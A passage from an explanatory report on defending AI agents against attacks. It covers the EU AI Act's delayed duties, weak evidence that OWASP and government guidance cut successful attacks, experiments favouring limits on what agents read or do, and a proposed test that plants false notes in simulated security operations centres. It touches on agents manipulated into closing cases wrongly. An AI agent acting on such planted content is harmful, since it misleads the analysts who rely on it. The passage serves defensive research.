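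The duties do not apply yet. Those for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The law postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Do these measures reduce successful attacks?

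Neither set of government guidance reports a test of whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer successful attacks. The incidents behind OWASP's list are evidence that agents can fail in these ways, but not of how well the countermeasures work. Article 15 does not yet apply, so it cannot have had a measurable effect as a binding duty.

The available evidence concerns individual measures. The strongest evidence, from experiments by Pasquini and colleagues and by Shah, supports limiting what an agent may read or do. The evidence on transparency is weaker. Nobody measured whether the screenshots in the university's SOC helped analysts detect manipulation, and Microsoft's trial did not separate the effect of the agent's explanations from the effect of its verdicts.

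Researchers could test whether full provenance records help by planting the same false notes in several simulated SOCs, giving only half of the teams full records, and comparing how many wrong closures each team found and how long it took. Comparing real organisations would be harder because those that follow the guidance most closely probably also have more staff and money, and their better logs may lead them to discover and report more attacks.
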